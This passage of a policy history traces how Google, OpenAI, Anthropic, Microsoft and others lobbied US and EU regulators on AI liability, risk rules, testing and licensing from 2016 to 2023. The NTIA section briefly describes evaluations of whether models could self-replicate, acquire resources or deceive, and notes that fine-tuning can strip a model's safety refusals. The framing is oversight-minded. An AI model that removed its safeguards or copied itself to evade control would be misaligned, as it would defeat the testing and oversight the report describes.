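It also called for NIST to set standards for forecasts about AI. A well-formed forecast gives an unambiguous event, a probability and a deadline, so that anyone can score it afterwards. One method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. A 5% forecast scores 0.0025 if the event doesn't happen and 0.9025 if it does. A long record of scores would help officials decide whose predictions to believe. This would have been useful in 2016, when experts disagreed widely about how soon advanced AI might arrive.

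### Google's case on liability

A few comments on the 2018 request addressed who should be responsible for mistakes, and they leaned towards deployers. According to NSCAI's summary, the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, held institutions responsible for decisions made by the algorithms they use. The Center for Data Innovation questioned whether an algorithm's creator, rather than its users, should be blamed for errors.

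Google argued in its white paper that the organisation using AI should remain responsible for its decisions, however complex the system. It said developers should help their clients understand the risks, for example by warning them about the limits of an off-the-shelf model. Google thought existing liability law "largely fit" to deal with AI, since courts had long handled complicated supply chains such as carmaking. But it conceded that a victim may be unable to tell whom to blame when many parties contribute to an AI system.

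Google opposed two of the remedies the European Commission was considering for this. It argued that strict liability for AI systems could make a firm pay for problems it did not know about and could not influence. It also argued that joint liability, which lets a victim claim from any of the firms involved, would give small firms less reason to be careful, because plaintiffs would go after the big ones. But a big firm that pays can often recover money from its partners under their contracts, which weakens the second argument. Google also had an interest in opposing joint liability, since it would have been one of the big firms.

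Google wanted changes to general liability law only after thorough research had shown that existing law was failing. Until then, the woman who lost her $15,000 deposit would continue to bear the loss if she had to prove fault. For particular sectors, Google suggested considering caps on damages and safe harbours, which protect firms that meet set conditions. If a law capped damages at $10 million and a medical system caused $50 million of harm, others would bear the remaining $40 million. Google was also willing to discuss compulsory insurance, which could compensate victims without a long argument over blame.

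Google had claimed that self-regulation and existing law were largely successful at curbing inappropriate uses of AI. The German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic policy organisation, criticised this position in *AI Tool Builders and Their Users*, published the same month as the February 2019 executive order. The Fund described Google's approach as leaning heavily on self-regulation, much like the internet policy of the 1990s, and answered Google's claim with two counterexamples. American courts were still using COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes, after journalists had reported racial bias in it, and several commercial face recognition systems were much less accurate for women and people with darker skin.

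The German Marshall Fund also accused Google of wanting to reduce its own legal responsibility. The passage it quoted does not quite show that, because Google was asking there for caution about changing the law, which would have left its existing duties in place. Google's interest in caps and safe harbours is better evidence for the charge. The Fund's strongest evidence was historical. It said that early limits on liability in software licences had led to "radical underinvestment in security during the PC era", and that companies such as Microsoft began major security work only after serious flaws came to light. If that account is right, a developer that doesn't expect to pay for failures will spend too little on preventing them. The two sides did agree that AI did not need a separate field of regulation.

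### OMB's draft guidance

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published its *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* on January 13, 2020. The draft told federal agencies how to approach regulating AI outside government. OMB officials wrote that agencies "must avoid a precautionary approach" that held AI to an impossibly high standard, as quoted by the reporter Andrew Eversden. Where AI carried risks, under the draft, agencies should compare its costs and benefits with those of the systems it would complement or replace.

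Google had made a similar argument in 2019. If doctors miss 8 cancers in every 100 and an AI system misses 5, refusing to use the system denies 3 patients an early diagnosis. This comparison works only when the AI system replaces a service with a known failure rate, which a model that automates cyberattacks does not. A good average record would also be weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

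Trade associations welcomed the draft. The American Bankers Association, whose members mostly deploy AI, supported its principles-based approach. Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large employers, wanted a framework that "spurs innovation" and described its members as both developers and users of AI. The technology group TechNet favoured flexible and non-regulatory approaches, and emphasised public trust and reducing bias. Companies that build AI and companies that buy it could agree because the draft mainly concerned how much agencies should regulate, and light regulation suited both. OMB issued the final memorandum, M-21-06, in November 2020.

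### The NIST risk framework

In July 2021, NIST published a request for comment that listed qualities a trustworthy system should have, such as accuracy, privacy, safety and security, and mentioned harm from misuse. It asked what was missing from the list. Google (2021) replied in August that NIST should concentrate on "risks that can be effectively estimated and mitigated". This makes sense for a company with a limited testing budget, but applied strictly, it would exclude the risks that most worried MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, which nobody could estimate well. In 2016, Ryan Hagemann had cited the difficulty of estimating risks as a reason not to regulate.

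Google acknowledged that AI had risks and that few accepted measures of them existed, but it said that "our biggest risk would be not encouraging the responsible use of AI" and warned against letting "unfounded fears" hold the technology back. It supported the plan to keep the framework voluntary and again preferred self-regulation, or co-regulation with government, within existing sector rules. But it also said that common standards could help third parties oversee and compare systems, and that certification could help companies show that they complied with laws such as the AI Act, which the European Commission had just proposed.

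Parts of the comment closely follow the 2019 white paper. In 2019 Google warned that a patchwork of national rules would slow AI development while "risking a race to the bottom". In 2021 it repeated the concern about slower development but no longer mentioned a race to the bottom, saying instead that fragmented rules might limit which products consumers could buy. It also specified that international norms should rest on voluntary standards.

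The framework that NIST published in January 2023 divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST had already announced in 2021 that it intended the framework to be voluntary, so that decision can't be credited to Google's comment. The framework's general design resembles the accountability framework that IBM requested in 2019.

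## 2020 to 2023: European consultations on the AI Act and liability

The European Commission was preparing legislation, while the US agencies were mostly asking about research, standards or guidance. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper that outlined binding requirements for "high-risk" AI, and asked the public about them. It proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and took feedback on the text until August. A separate consultation on liability began that summer, continued with a questionnaire from October 2021 to January 2022, and led to two proposed directives in September 2022. Directives are EU laws that member states must write into national law. Companies had more at stake in these consultations than in a NIST docket, and they were more specific about what they would accept.

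### Who answered

The White Paper consultation drew 1,215 survey responses between February and June 2020, 84% of them from EU member states, according to the European Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020). Respondents also sent just over 400 position papers. AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020) gives a total of over 1,250 replies, which includes papers submitted without a survey response.

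In 2016 the US Chamber of Commerce told OSTP that existing laws covered AI well. But only 3% of respondents to the European Commission's consultation thought current legislation was fully sufficient, while 42% wanted a new law and 33% thought existing laws might have gaps. Businesses were more cautious, but their most common answer was still that existing laws might have gaps.

Small and medium-sized companies were more likely than large ones to see a need for new legislation (41% against 11%). The Commission also asked about amending the Product Liability Directive, the 1985 law that makes producers pay for damage caused by defective products. Among the smaller companies, 62% were in favour, compared with 32% of the large ones. One possible reason is that small firms more often buy AI than build it, and buyers gain when the law holds suppliers responsible.

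The White Paper responses are the best evidence of how business as a whole differed from everyone else, because the later consultations were narrower and drew fewer submissions. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) analysed the responses statistically in *AI Regulation in the European Union*. They started with 1,216 responses and removed 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from organisations outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505. Non-European companies stayed in the sample if they reported an office in the EU.

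The researchers built two scores from the Commission's questionnaire. One averages each respondent's answers to six questions about concerns that AI may endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, act in ways nobody can explain, make it harder to get compensation, or be inaccurate. The other averages six answers about how important mandatory requirements were for training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety rules. All answers run from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The table gives the average scores their statistical model predicts for each group.

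| Type of respondent | Number | Concern about AI | Preferred strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less concerned than the other groups and wanted looser rules, but on average they still rated mandatory requirements as important. Technology firms scored about 0.4 points lower on concern than other businesses, though the difference was only weakly significant, and wanted rules about as strict. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that technology firms may value a predictable legal environment even when they see less danger.

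The gap between business and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. From the weakest to the strongest sector on the researchers' index, a business's predicted concern falls from about 4.1 to 3.8, and its preferred strictness from 4.4 to 4.1. The researchers suggest this is because companies in the leading countries expect to gain most from a common European market.

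The strictness score probably overstates business support for regulation. One of its six items covered "clear" liability and safety rules, and a company that wanted clear limits on its own liability could have answered 5. None of the items covered who would check compliance, the issue on which the written comments differed most. The scores also don't measure views on catastrophic risk, because the questionnaire did not list weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control as possible concerns.

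### What counts as AI, and as high-risk

The definition of AI determines who the law applies to. Google called the Commission's definition too broad in its May 2020 feedback, according to the news site Rappler. Critics also objected to the April 2021 proposal, because its definition covered statistical methods as well as machine learning. National AI associations from seven countries made the same complaint in the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). That October, ten organisations, including CCIA and ITI, wrote in a *Joint Letter on the European Commission’s Proposal for an AI Act* (2021) that the definition included tools "utilized by most software companies".

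DIGITALEUROPE (2020), which represents the digital industry, recommended using the OECD's definition of AI or the one from the Commission's expert group, of which it was a member. But the OECD's definition is also broad, covering any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A simple credit-scoring formula might qualify. DIGITALEUROPE's stronger argument was that sharing a definition with other countries would help companies that sell in all of them. Some civil society groups thought the White Paper's definition was too narrow and wanted it to include automated decision-making generally.

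The disagreement over which uses were high-risk was more important, since most of the duties applied only to those uses. The White Paper proposed a two-part test: an application was high-risk if it was in a risky sector and was used in a risky way. Some uses, such as recruitment, would count as high-risk in any sector. The AI Act proposal replaced this test with a list of high-risk uses, and added AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products.

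Business broadly accepted the idea of regulating by risk. Google had asked the EU to rely on existing law where it could, according to Insurance Journal (2020), but it agreed that some uses deserved extra safeguards. Microsoft's *Trust and Excellence Made in Europe* (2020) commended the Commission for its initiative. The arguments were about which uses should count as high-risk. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the assessment to consider how likely a harm was as well as how severe, and to count the benefits lost if nobody used the system. It also wanted to remove "immaterial damages" from the definition of risk, because the term could mean anything from economic loss to emotional distress. The woman in the refused-loan example lost only her deposit, so if the term covered economic loss, removing it would have meant that her case did not help to make credit scoring high-risk. Elsewhere in its paper, DIGITALEUROPE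 accepted that the law might set accuracy thresholds across ethnic groups.

Some objections came from particular industries. The *Joint Letter on the European Commission’s Proposal for an AI Act* questioned whether using AI to allocate tasks to workers should be high-risk, since digital marketplaces depend on it. Its signatories included associations of delivery and ride-hailing platforms.

In *A Balancing Act* (2021), Microsoft said there was room to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights, including when police use remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. A year earlier, DIGITALEUROPE had written that existing rights and legislation already provided many safeguards in that area.

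### Self-assessment or outside assessment

The White Paper envisaged a compulsory conformity assessment, a check before sale that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. *Responding to the European Commission’s AI white paper*, Google's summary of its submission, proposed that where a regulator already reviews a product, as with medical devices, that review should expand to cover AI. For the "(probably) rare" high-risk uses that no existing regulation obviously covered, it proposed that companies assess themselves against official guidance and document the risks, possibly with further scrutiny after launch. Google had told NIST and others something similar in 2019.

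DIGITALEUROPE went further, preferring internal governance to mandatory assessment. It said any new AI assessment should be a self-assessment, limited to cases where serious harm to health or safety was a real possibility. It also suggested voluntary certification of a company's processes instead of its products, because developers update AI systems often and certifying one version gives little assurance about the next, while a certified process can cover many versions. This approach has the same weakness as the process standard Microsoft recommended in 2019.

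Of all respondents, 28% explicitly chose external assessment of high-risk applications and 21% chose self-assessment before sale. Tallberg and colleagues report that PICUM, an NGO that works with undocumented migrants, wanted "a trusted external actor" to evaluate compliance. The Commission's 2021 proposal nevertheless let companies assess most of the listed high-risk systems themselves. It kept outside assessment mainly for remote biometric identification and for products that already needed it. The lobbying may have influenced this choice, but self-assessment was also the normal method in EU product law.

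If companies check themselves, a lot depends on what officials can inspect later. The proposal allowed authorities to demand a system's source code in some circumstances. The joint letter "strongly" disagreed, calling the requirement disproportionate as drafted and asking for trade secrets law to protect the code. Its objection to the requirement that training data be complete and "free of any errors" was stronger, because no large data set could meet that standard.

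### General-purpose systems: developer or deployer

The AI Act proposal put most duties on the "provider" of a high-risk system, and whether a system was high-risk depended largely on its intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose. For example, a recruitment agency might rent a language model online and use it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Because ranking applicants was on the high-risk list, someone would have to document the training data, test the tool's accuracy and arrange for human oversight. The agency cannot inspect the data the model learned from, and the model's developer, which has that data, may not know that anyone is using the model to rank applicants.

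BSA (2020) had recommended giving responsibility to "the most appropriate entity, either the AI developer or AI deployer". That wording leaves open which of the two is more appropriate.

Developers of general-purpose systems argued that responsibility for meeting the Act's requirements usually belonged with the deployer. According to the joint letter, companies that offer such systems often have neither the knowledge nor the means to comply. For example, a harmless tool for detecting deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, becomes high-risk if police use it in an investigation, even if its developer has changed nothing. The signatories also argued that monitoring after sale is difficult because suppliers often cannot see how customers have built a service into their own systems. Google and Microsoft also wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that set out to apply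 AI to a high-risk use, according to *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, an investigation for TIME (Perrigo, 2023).

The argument is sound for duties that depend on context, because a model's developer cannot train the recruitment agency's staff or decide when a person should overrule the ranking. It is weak for duties that concern the model itself. If the model learned to prefer men's names, every customer that uses it to rank people inherits the fault, and a small agency has little chance of finding the cause or retraining the model. The joint letter partly conceded this by saying that suppliers would often need to work with customers to address risks, which sounds more like a shared duty than the customer's alone.

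EU lawmakers moved towards covering developers of general-purpose AI systems under the AI Act in 2022. In June the French government, then chairing the Council of member states, circulated a text that would apply the Act to these systems unless their providers met certain conditions. A draft report in the European Parliament would have automatically classified many text and image generators as high-risk. ChatGPT came out that November, and its popularity surprised EU legislators (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*).

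In June 2023, the Parliament settled on a compromise that created a separate category for "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, and gave their developers a shorter list of duties. They would have to assess risks, prevent the model from generating illegal content and disclose whether they had trained it on copyrighted material. The dispute then turned to the length of that list. During the final negotiations, Microsoft asked lawmakers in *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) to place duties "at the right level within the technology stack", the layers of companies between a model and its final use. The law that the EU adopted in 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models.

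### OpenAI's paper to EU officials

Most of these documents were written with the expectation that outsiders would read them. OpenAI's seven-page paper of September 2022 shows what one developer asked for when it was not addressing the public. The company sent the paper to Commission and Council officials, and it became public only because TIME obtained it through freedom of information requests and published it in June 2023.

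OpenAI supported the Act's aims but wanted to keep its own products out of the high-risk category. It wrote of its language model at the time, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", but admitted that customers could use the model in high-risk ways. It said that it reviewed customers and restricted what they could do, and that it would not, for example, support using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job.

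OpenAI's best argument concerned the French text, which exempted providers from the high-risk duties if their instructions excluded every high-risk use, unless they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI noticed that this would discourage developers from studying misuse, because doing so would give them such reasons. It proposed to exempt providers that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse, and took reasonable measures against it. This removes the incentive to avoid studying misuse, but OpenAI's proposed text did not require anyone outside the company to judge whether the assessments were thorough or the measures reasonable.

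The paper also made three narrower requests:

- **Generated content.** The Parliament's draft treated a system as high-risk if its text could pass for human writing. OpenAI thought the Act's transparency rules, which require disclosure that content is artificial, were enough.
- **Safety updates.** A substantial change to a high-risk system would trigger a new conformity assessment. OpenAI wanted an exception for changes that reduce risk, because an assessment could delay an urgent fix. If the change turned out to cause harm, the provider would withdraw it and have it assessed.
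- **Hiring and education.** OpenAI agreed that AI used as a primary input to hiring decisions should be high-risk. It did not want the category to include drafting job advertisements or exam questions that a person would then review.

Besides asking for less regulation, it expected new high-risk uses to emerge and supported a fast way to add them to the list and a way to remove others.

OpenAI wrote almost nothing about catastrophic risk in the paper. It mentioned its mission of developing "safe and beneficial AGI" and discussed deepfakes, hate speech and disinformation, but not weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. It came closer to the subject in a meeting with the Commission on March 31, 2023, when it told officials it could adjust a model to refuse requests for information on creating dangerous substances.

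In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the US Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences. Perrigo contrasted such public appeals with the company's lobbying in Brussels. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now read OpenAI's paper as "trust us to self-regulate", and complained that the company boasted about its safety measures but resisted making them a legal minimum.

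The two positions are compatible if OpenAI thought GPT-3 was not one of the most powerful systems, which were the ones Altman was talking about. Some of the difference may also reflect a real change of mind, since OpenAI released ChatGPT and a stronger model, GPT-4, in the eight months between them. But OpenAI could have used the paper to ask for outside testing of advanced models, and it did not. The company was precise in private about the duties it wanted to avoid, although in public it was enthusiastic about a licensing system that did not yet exist. A Commission source told Perrigo that at an earlier meeting, in June 2022, OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

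The Parliament's text of June 2023 left out the provision on human-like content, and an exemption for AI that only assists human decisions met much of OpenAI's request on hiring and education. "They got what they asked for", said Sarah Chander of EDRi. The result fits that description, but Google and Microsoft had also been pressing for lighter duties on general-purpose systems, so the influence of OpenAI's paper is hard to isolate.

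### Strict liability and the burden of proof

Of the businesses asked in 2020 whether to amend the Product Liability Directive, 38% said yes and 30% said no. Large companies and their associations tended to think existing rules were sufficient. DIGITALEUROPE saw "little to no gaps", though it was open to guidance and possibly strict liability in specific high-risk cases. CCIA's European branch warned that strict liability for AI "would have a chilling effect on innovation".

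Google made the fullest argument in 2021 in *Consultation on the inception impact assessment for adapting liability rules*, its response to the Commission's early outline of options. It repeated its 2019 objection to strict liability with a new example. If someone uses a general translation system to translate medical advice and the translation is wrong, the developer should not be liable, Google argued, because it never intended that use. Google added that nobody has ever written complex software without bugs, so liability for every bug could stop companies from releasing almost any software in Europe.

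Google also claimed that legal systems reserve strict liability for "abnormally hazardous situations". This is hard to reconcile with the Product Liability Directive, which Google itself described as a strict liability regime and which covers ordinary goods such as toasters. Under the Directive, a claimant must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that the defect caused the damage, so producers are not liable for every bug.

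The objection to covering more kinds of loss was stronger. Google gave the example of a student who loses a term paper in a software crash, fails a course, and sues for an extra year of study and the lost income. Such losses can be far out of proportion to the fault, and courts need to examine how closely the two are connected. As a compromise, Google proposed treating software as a "quasi-product" when people use it like a product and it can cause physical damage, as with software in medical devices.

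It also defended the directive's minimum claim for property damage, then €500, on the grounds that one faulty line of code in millions of devices might otherwise produce millions of small lawsuits. The same example can also be an argument against the minimum. If a defect does €100 of damage to each of a million devices, the owners lose €100 million in total and can't use the directive to recover any of it.

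Google thought victims should generally continue to bear the burden of proving what had harmed them. It accepted a change only if the properties of a specific AI system made proof unreasonably difficult. In those cases, it wanted courts to consider how likely the technology was to have contributed to the harm, how serious the harm was and whether anyone could trace the cause afterwards. This position went a little further than Google's 2019 white paper, but the company still preferred to wait until the AI Act was in force, since the Act's documentation requirements might make proof easier.

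The Commission did not wait. Its two proposals of September 2022 gave Google part of what it wanted:

- **The revised Product Liability Directive** covered software, including AI systems, and kept liability strict. It removed the €500 minimum and added compensation for lost data and for medically recognised psychological harm. A court could presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult.
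- **The AI Liability Directive** dealt with claims based on fault. It let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It also created a presumption of causation, which a defendant could rebut. The claimant had to show that the defendant had broken a duty of care, that this had probably affected what the AI system did, and that the system's output had caused the damage. The court would then presume the link between the broken duty and the output.

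The woman in the refused-loan example would not have recovered her $15,000 under either proposal. The revised Product Liability Directive did not cover purely financial losses, and the AI Liability Directive would still have required her to prove fault, when both firms had been careful. If the bank had ignored the developer's instructions, the AI Liability Directive would have spared her having to explain how that changed the model's decision. The EU adopted the revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, but the Commission later withdrew the AI Liability Directive.

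## 2023: The Commerce Department's docket on AI accountability

While EU lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, the US Commerce Department asked how outsiders could tell whether a company's AI systems were trustworthy. The department's NTIA published the request on April 13, 2023 and took comments until June 12. Its 34 questions dealt mainly with audits, assessments and certifications, but also covered licensing, lessons from other industries and the role of the federal government.

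NTIA used "accountability" to mean that companies must be able to assure others that their AI systems are trustworthy, and must face consequences when they are not (*Earned Trust through AI System Assurance*, 2024). The request covered any automated system that might affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services, so commenters could write about tools for sorting job applications or about the largest language models.

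NTIA received roughly 1,447 comments, and one of its employees read them all. About 1,250 came from individuals and about 175 from organisations. Of the organisations, 48% were from industry, 37% were nonprofit advocacy groups, and 15% were academic and research bodies.

### From GPT-4 to the extinction statement

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories in an open letter to pause their largest training runs for six months. Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency at a Senate subcommittee hearing on May 16. In his written testimony, reproduced in *AI labs' statements on governance*, he also called for "internal and external testing prior to release".

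On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. The Center for American Progress (2023), a think tank, cited press coverage of the statement in its comment to the docket.

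Comments were due thirteen days after the statement appeared, so readers can compare what the heads of these companies had just told the public with what the companies told officials.

### The dangers that developers named

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic used the word "extinction". OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) said that risks would grow as models became more capable, particularly if a malicious actor directed a model or the model was "not properly aligned with human values". OpenAI thought future models might "pose significant risks to public safety", but gave no example of what such a model might do.

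This was still a change for OpenAI. Its September 2022 paper to EU officials had proposed no special duties for more dangerous successors to GPT-3, but nine months later the company was asking the US government to prepare for such models.

In its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), Anthropic wanted tests of whether a model could upload itself to the internet and earn money, could design weapons, or could launch cyberattacks. It also wanted to measure whether a model could change the beliefs of a varied group of people, and it listed deception among the "critical risks". It warned that new models might bring unforeseen dangers, "even rising to the level of national security concerns".

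Anthropic's arrival explains some of the new attention to catastrophe, but not the change in OpenAI, which had commented on AI policy since 2016.

The older companies emphasised ordinary uses more. Google stressed that generative AI was only one kind of AI and that new rules should not hinder Search, Gmail, Maps or Translate, according to Torres in *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI Respond to Biden's Call for AI Accountability*. Google also said that even an imperfect AI system can improve a service or make it cheaper. Microsoft described an internal programme meant to keep machines under human control and cited its new Bing search engine as an example.

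IBM also commented, but it explained its position more fully at the May Senate hearing. Its chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery (2023), testified that "the hype around AI has created understandable confusion". IBM wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules that address specific harms and apply to whoever can best fix them, an approach that left little room for dangers nobody had yet observed.

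### Licences and registration

OpenAI supported both registration and licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models". Registration requires developers to tell the government about a model, while licensing requires them to get its permission. OpenAI suggested that developers might have to disclose large training runs, and might need a licence to create models likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". To keep the licence, they might have to assess risks before release and adopt strong security. OpenAI compared this to licensing in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. It also suggested licensing the companies that supply computing power, which would make the rules easier to enforce.

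OpenAI phrased most of these proposals conditionally, writing that developers "could be required" to take some steps and that it "could be appropriate to consider" others. It did not say who would decide whether earlier models had been shown to be safe, or how. Because the licensing proposal covered only future generations of models, OpenAI would not need a licence for GPT-4, which was already on the market.

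Anthropic focused on registration. Before starting a large training run, a developer would give its home government the planned size and type of the model, the computing power, the completion date, a safety plan and the procedures for halting the run. The government would keep the details confidential. Anthropic suggested an interim threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations of training. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold.

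Anthropic also explained why this threshold was a poor measure of danger. If a developer finds a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, the model may drop below the threshold without becoming any safer. Anthropic therefore wanted rules based on capabilities once good tests existed. It proposed a risk threshold for test results:

- **Below the threshold.** The developer confirms that it has complied with existing safety standards and releases the model.
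- **Above the threshold, with insufficient safeguards.** The developer halts deployment and notifies regulators, and somebody determines what safeguards are needed "before allowing deployment".

This would effectively have required a developer to get permission before releasing a dangerous model, though Anthropic did not call it a licence. The company also listed more intrusive measures for the government to explore, including a registry of advanced chips and on-site monitoring of developers.

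Microsoft asked for licensing of foundation models and of the infrastructure providers that run them, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA's Call For Accountability*. Microsoft (2023) backed licensing again outside the docket that July, promising to "support the development of a licensing regime" for highly capable models. Microsoft runs one of the largest cloud businesses, so it was offering to be licensed itself. It was also OpenAI's main investor, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected companies would be.

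The developers who asked for licences committed themselves to little by doing so in an NTIA docket, although volunteering for a burden usually makes a statement more credible. Critics also pointed out that licensing would protect established companies from newer and open-source rivals. By 2025 the same developers were asking the government for quite different things.

### Who would test the models

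Both OpenAI and Anthropic relied on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or behave dangerously. OpenAI used its own staff and outside experts, whom it selected and gave early access to new models. It also ran automated tests, but the examples it gave were tests for erotic, hateful and self-harm content, and it said it was still "exploring and building" tests for dangerous capabilities.

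OpenAI was cautious about outside assessment. It wrote that independent assessments "may be increasingly valuable", but raised unresolved questions about how to choose qualified assessors with the right incentives, what standard to apply, and how to account for systems changing after the assessment. In the meantime, it favoured voluntary commitments on testing before release. Altman had been firmer in his testimony a month earlier, when he called it "vital" that companies meet safety requirements that included external testing.

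*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), in which NTIA summarised the docket, listed OpenAI among the commenters who thought voluntary commitments would suffice. That is only partly fair, because OpenAI was willing to make risk assessments a condition of a licence, though it did not say that anyone outside the company would have to carry them out.

Anthropic wanted the government to "mandate external red teaming" before advanced AI could be released. Testing could take place at a central body such as NIST, or researchers could test the model remotely. Anthropic added that high-quality outside testing had to exist before it became compulsory, since nearly everyone skilled at it worked for AI companies. The requirement would therefore have taken effect only after the government had paid to develop the field.

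Anthropic said outside testers would need more than ordinary customer access. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a malicious user might remove those refusals through fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. A tester who can only type questions sees the refusals and may conclude that the model is safe. Testers need to fine-tune the model to find out what it can do. But giving them the model's weights would make theft easier, so Anthropic was building an interface that let testers fine-tune a model without seeing the weights.

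Since November 2022, Anthropic had worked with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, to test whether its models could "survive and spread" by copying themselves and acquiring resources. It had learned that auditors still relied heavily on the company's staff, who knew best how to draw out what a model could do. Anthropic acknowledged that this created a conflict of interest and suggested that auditors and companies temporarily exchange staff, which would spread expertise but might also bring the two sides closer together.

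Anthropic called existing tests "an incomplete patchwork" and said that many people outside AI companies assumed they were better than they were. One test of social bias had taken eight people six months to build. An automated test for toxic language relied on software that wrongly flagged African American Vernacular English. Even a careful red team that found nothing dangerous could have missed something. Anthropic had an interest in saying this because it was asking for public research money, but these admissions also made it harder for any developer to call a model safe because of its test results.

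Anthropic wanted testing to be mandatory, but it also warned officials against fixed standards and wanted companies and auditors to treat the search for hidden capabilities as joint research "rather than a compliance exercise". These positions were hard to reconcile, because a law that requires a test has to define what counts as passing. Anthropic proposed to resolve this by requiring disclosure of test methods and results first and setting standards later.

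Microsoft recommended impact assessments and red teaming, especially for high-risk systems, building on the NIST framework. It also wanted a public registry of high-risk systems. Google supported independent risk assessments for high-risk systems, with deployers responsible for obtaining them. This went beyond the self-assessment it had favoured in 2019. In IBM's written answers to senators after the hearing, Montgomery (2023) endorsed impact assessments for high-risk systems and disclosure when consumers deal with AI.

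### A "Department of AI"

The companies disagreed more openly about who should enforce these rules. Microsoft had endorsed a new regulator in a paper published in May. OpenAI's comment supported licences without saying who should issue them. The Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* reported that both companies called for a new agency, but OpenAI's comment does not contain that proposal, which Altman had made in Congress.

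Google wanted "a hub-and-spoke approach", as quoted in Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'*. NIST would be the hub, advising the agencies that already supervised banks, hospitals and other sectors. Those agencies would explain how their existing powers applied to AI. Google thought this would work better than a new agency writing "upstream rules that are not adaptable to the diverse contexts" in which people use AI. Google had told NIST much the same in 2019.

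The plan has two gaps. The Washington Examiner noted that NIST has no enforcement authority, so the hub could give advice but could not stop a release. The sectoral agencies have enforcement powers, but a bank supervisor, for example, has no reason to examine a general-purpose model until a bank wants to use it. OpenAI said that developers had to be careful with their most advanced models "regardless of the particular domains in which such models may be used".

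Opponents of a central regulator worried about delay. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to treating AI products as "guilty until proven innocent" and argued that approval before sale would keep useful medical, financial and educational tools from the public. That loss would be serious if licensing covered every AI product, but much smaller if it covered only a few future models, as OpenAI proposed.

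Other commenters suggested ways to combine the two approaches. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, wanted sectoral agencies to handle immediate harms while a new central regulator built expertise. Researchers from Boston University and the University of Chicago proposed a "meta-agency" that would write basic safety rules for AI and lend its specialists to other agencies. Consumer Reports thought the Federal Trade Commission was the best existing agency to take responsibility.

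### Developers, deployers and liability

OpenAI did not discuss liability. Anthropic opposed making developers "solely responsible for all potential harms" because they cannot predict every use of a general-purpose model. It wanted to divide responsibility based on how much a customer had altered the model, how carefully companies had vetted customers and users, and what the model was used for.

Anthropic's contract terms prohibited customers from using its models for "determining financial eligibility". A bank that used one to reject mortgage applicants would be breaking those terms, so in the case of the refused loan, the bank would probably bear most of the $15,000. If Anthropic had known about the bank's plans and done nothing, its poor vetting would count against it.

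Anthropic was more open to another kind of liability. It suggested that carefully tailored rules could penalise developers for "failing to adequately evaluate and disclose risks". Johnson & Johnson, which deploys AI in health care, wanted officials to favour "find-and-fix" over "find-and-fine", so that companies would not suffer for discovering their own errors. Both were worried that companies would avoid looking for problems. A company with a dangerous model and a tight schedule has more reason to look for faults if it can be penalised for not looking, as Anthropic suggested, than if it is merely punished less for what it finds.

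Other commenters also disagreed about who should be responsible. The Center for Data Innovation wanted regulators to focus on deployers, who decide how an algorithm affects people. Salesforce, whose customers use its AI to deal with their own customers, wanted responsibilities to follow each company's role. Goodman concluded that developers and deployers had to share responsibility, because developers make critical early decisions and know the most about a model, while deployers control the setting and may change the model themselves. She left the question of how to divide that responsibility to later work.

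Senator Richard Durbin made the strongest statement on liability, writing on behalf of the Senate Judiciary Committee that it might be appropriate to impose strict liability where the law had gaps. He added that "perhaps most importantly" the government should resist efforts to exempt companies from liability for harm caused by AI.

### Trade associations and impact assessments

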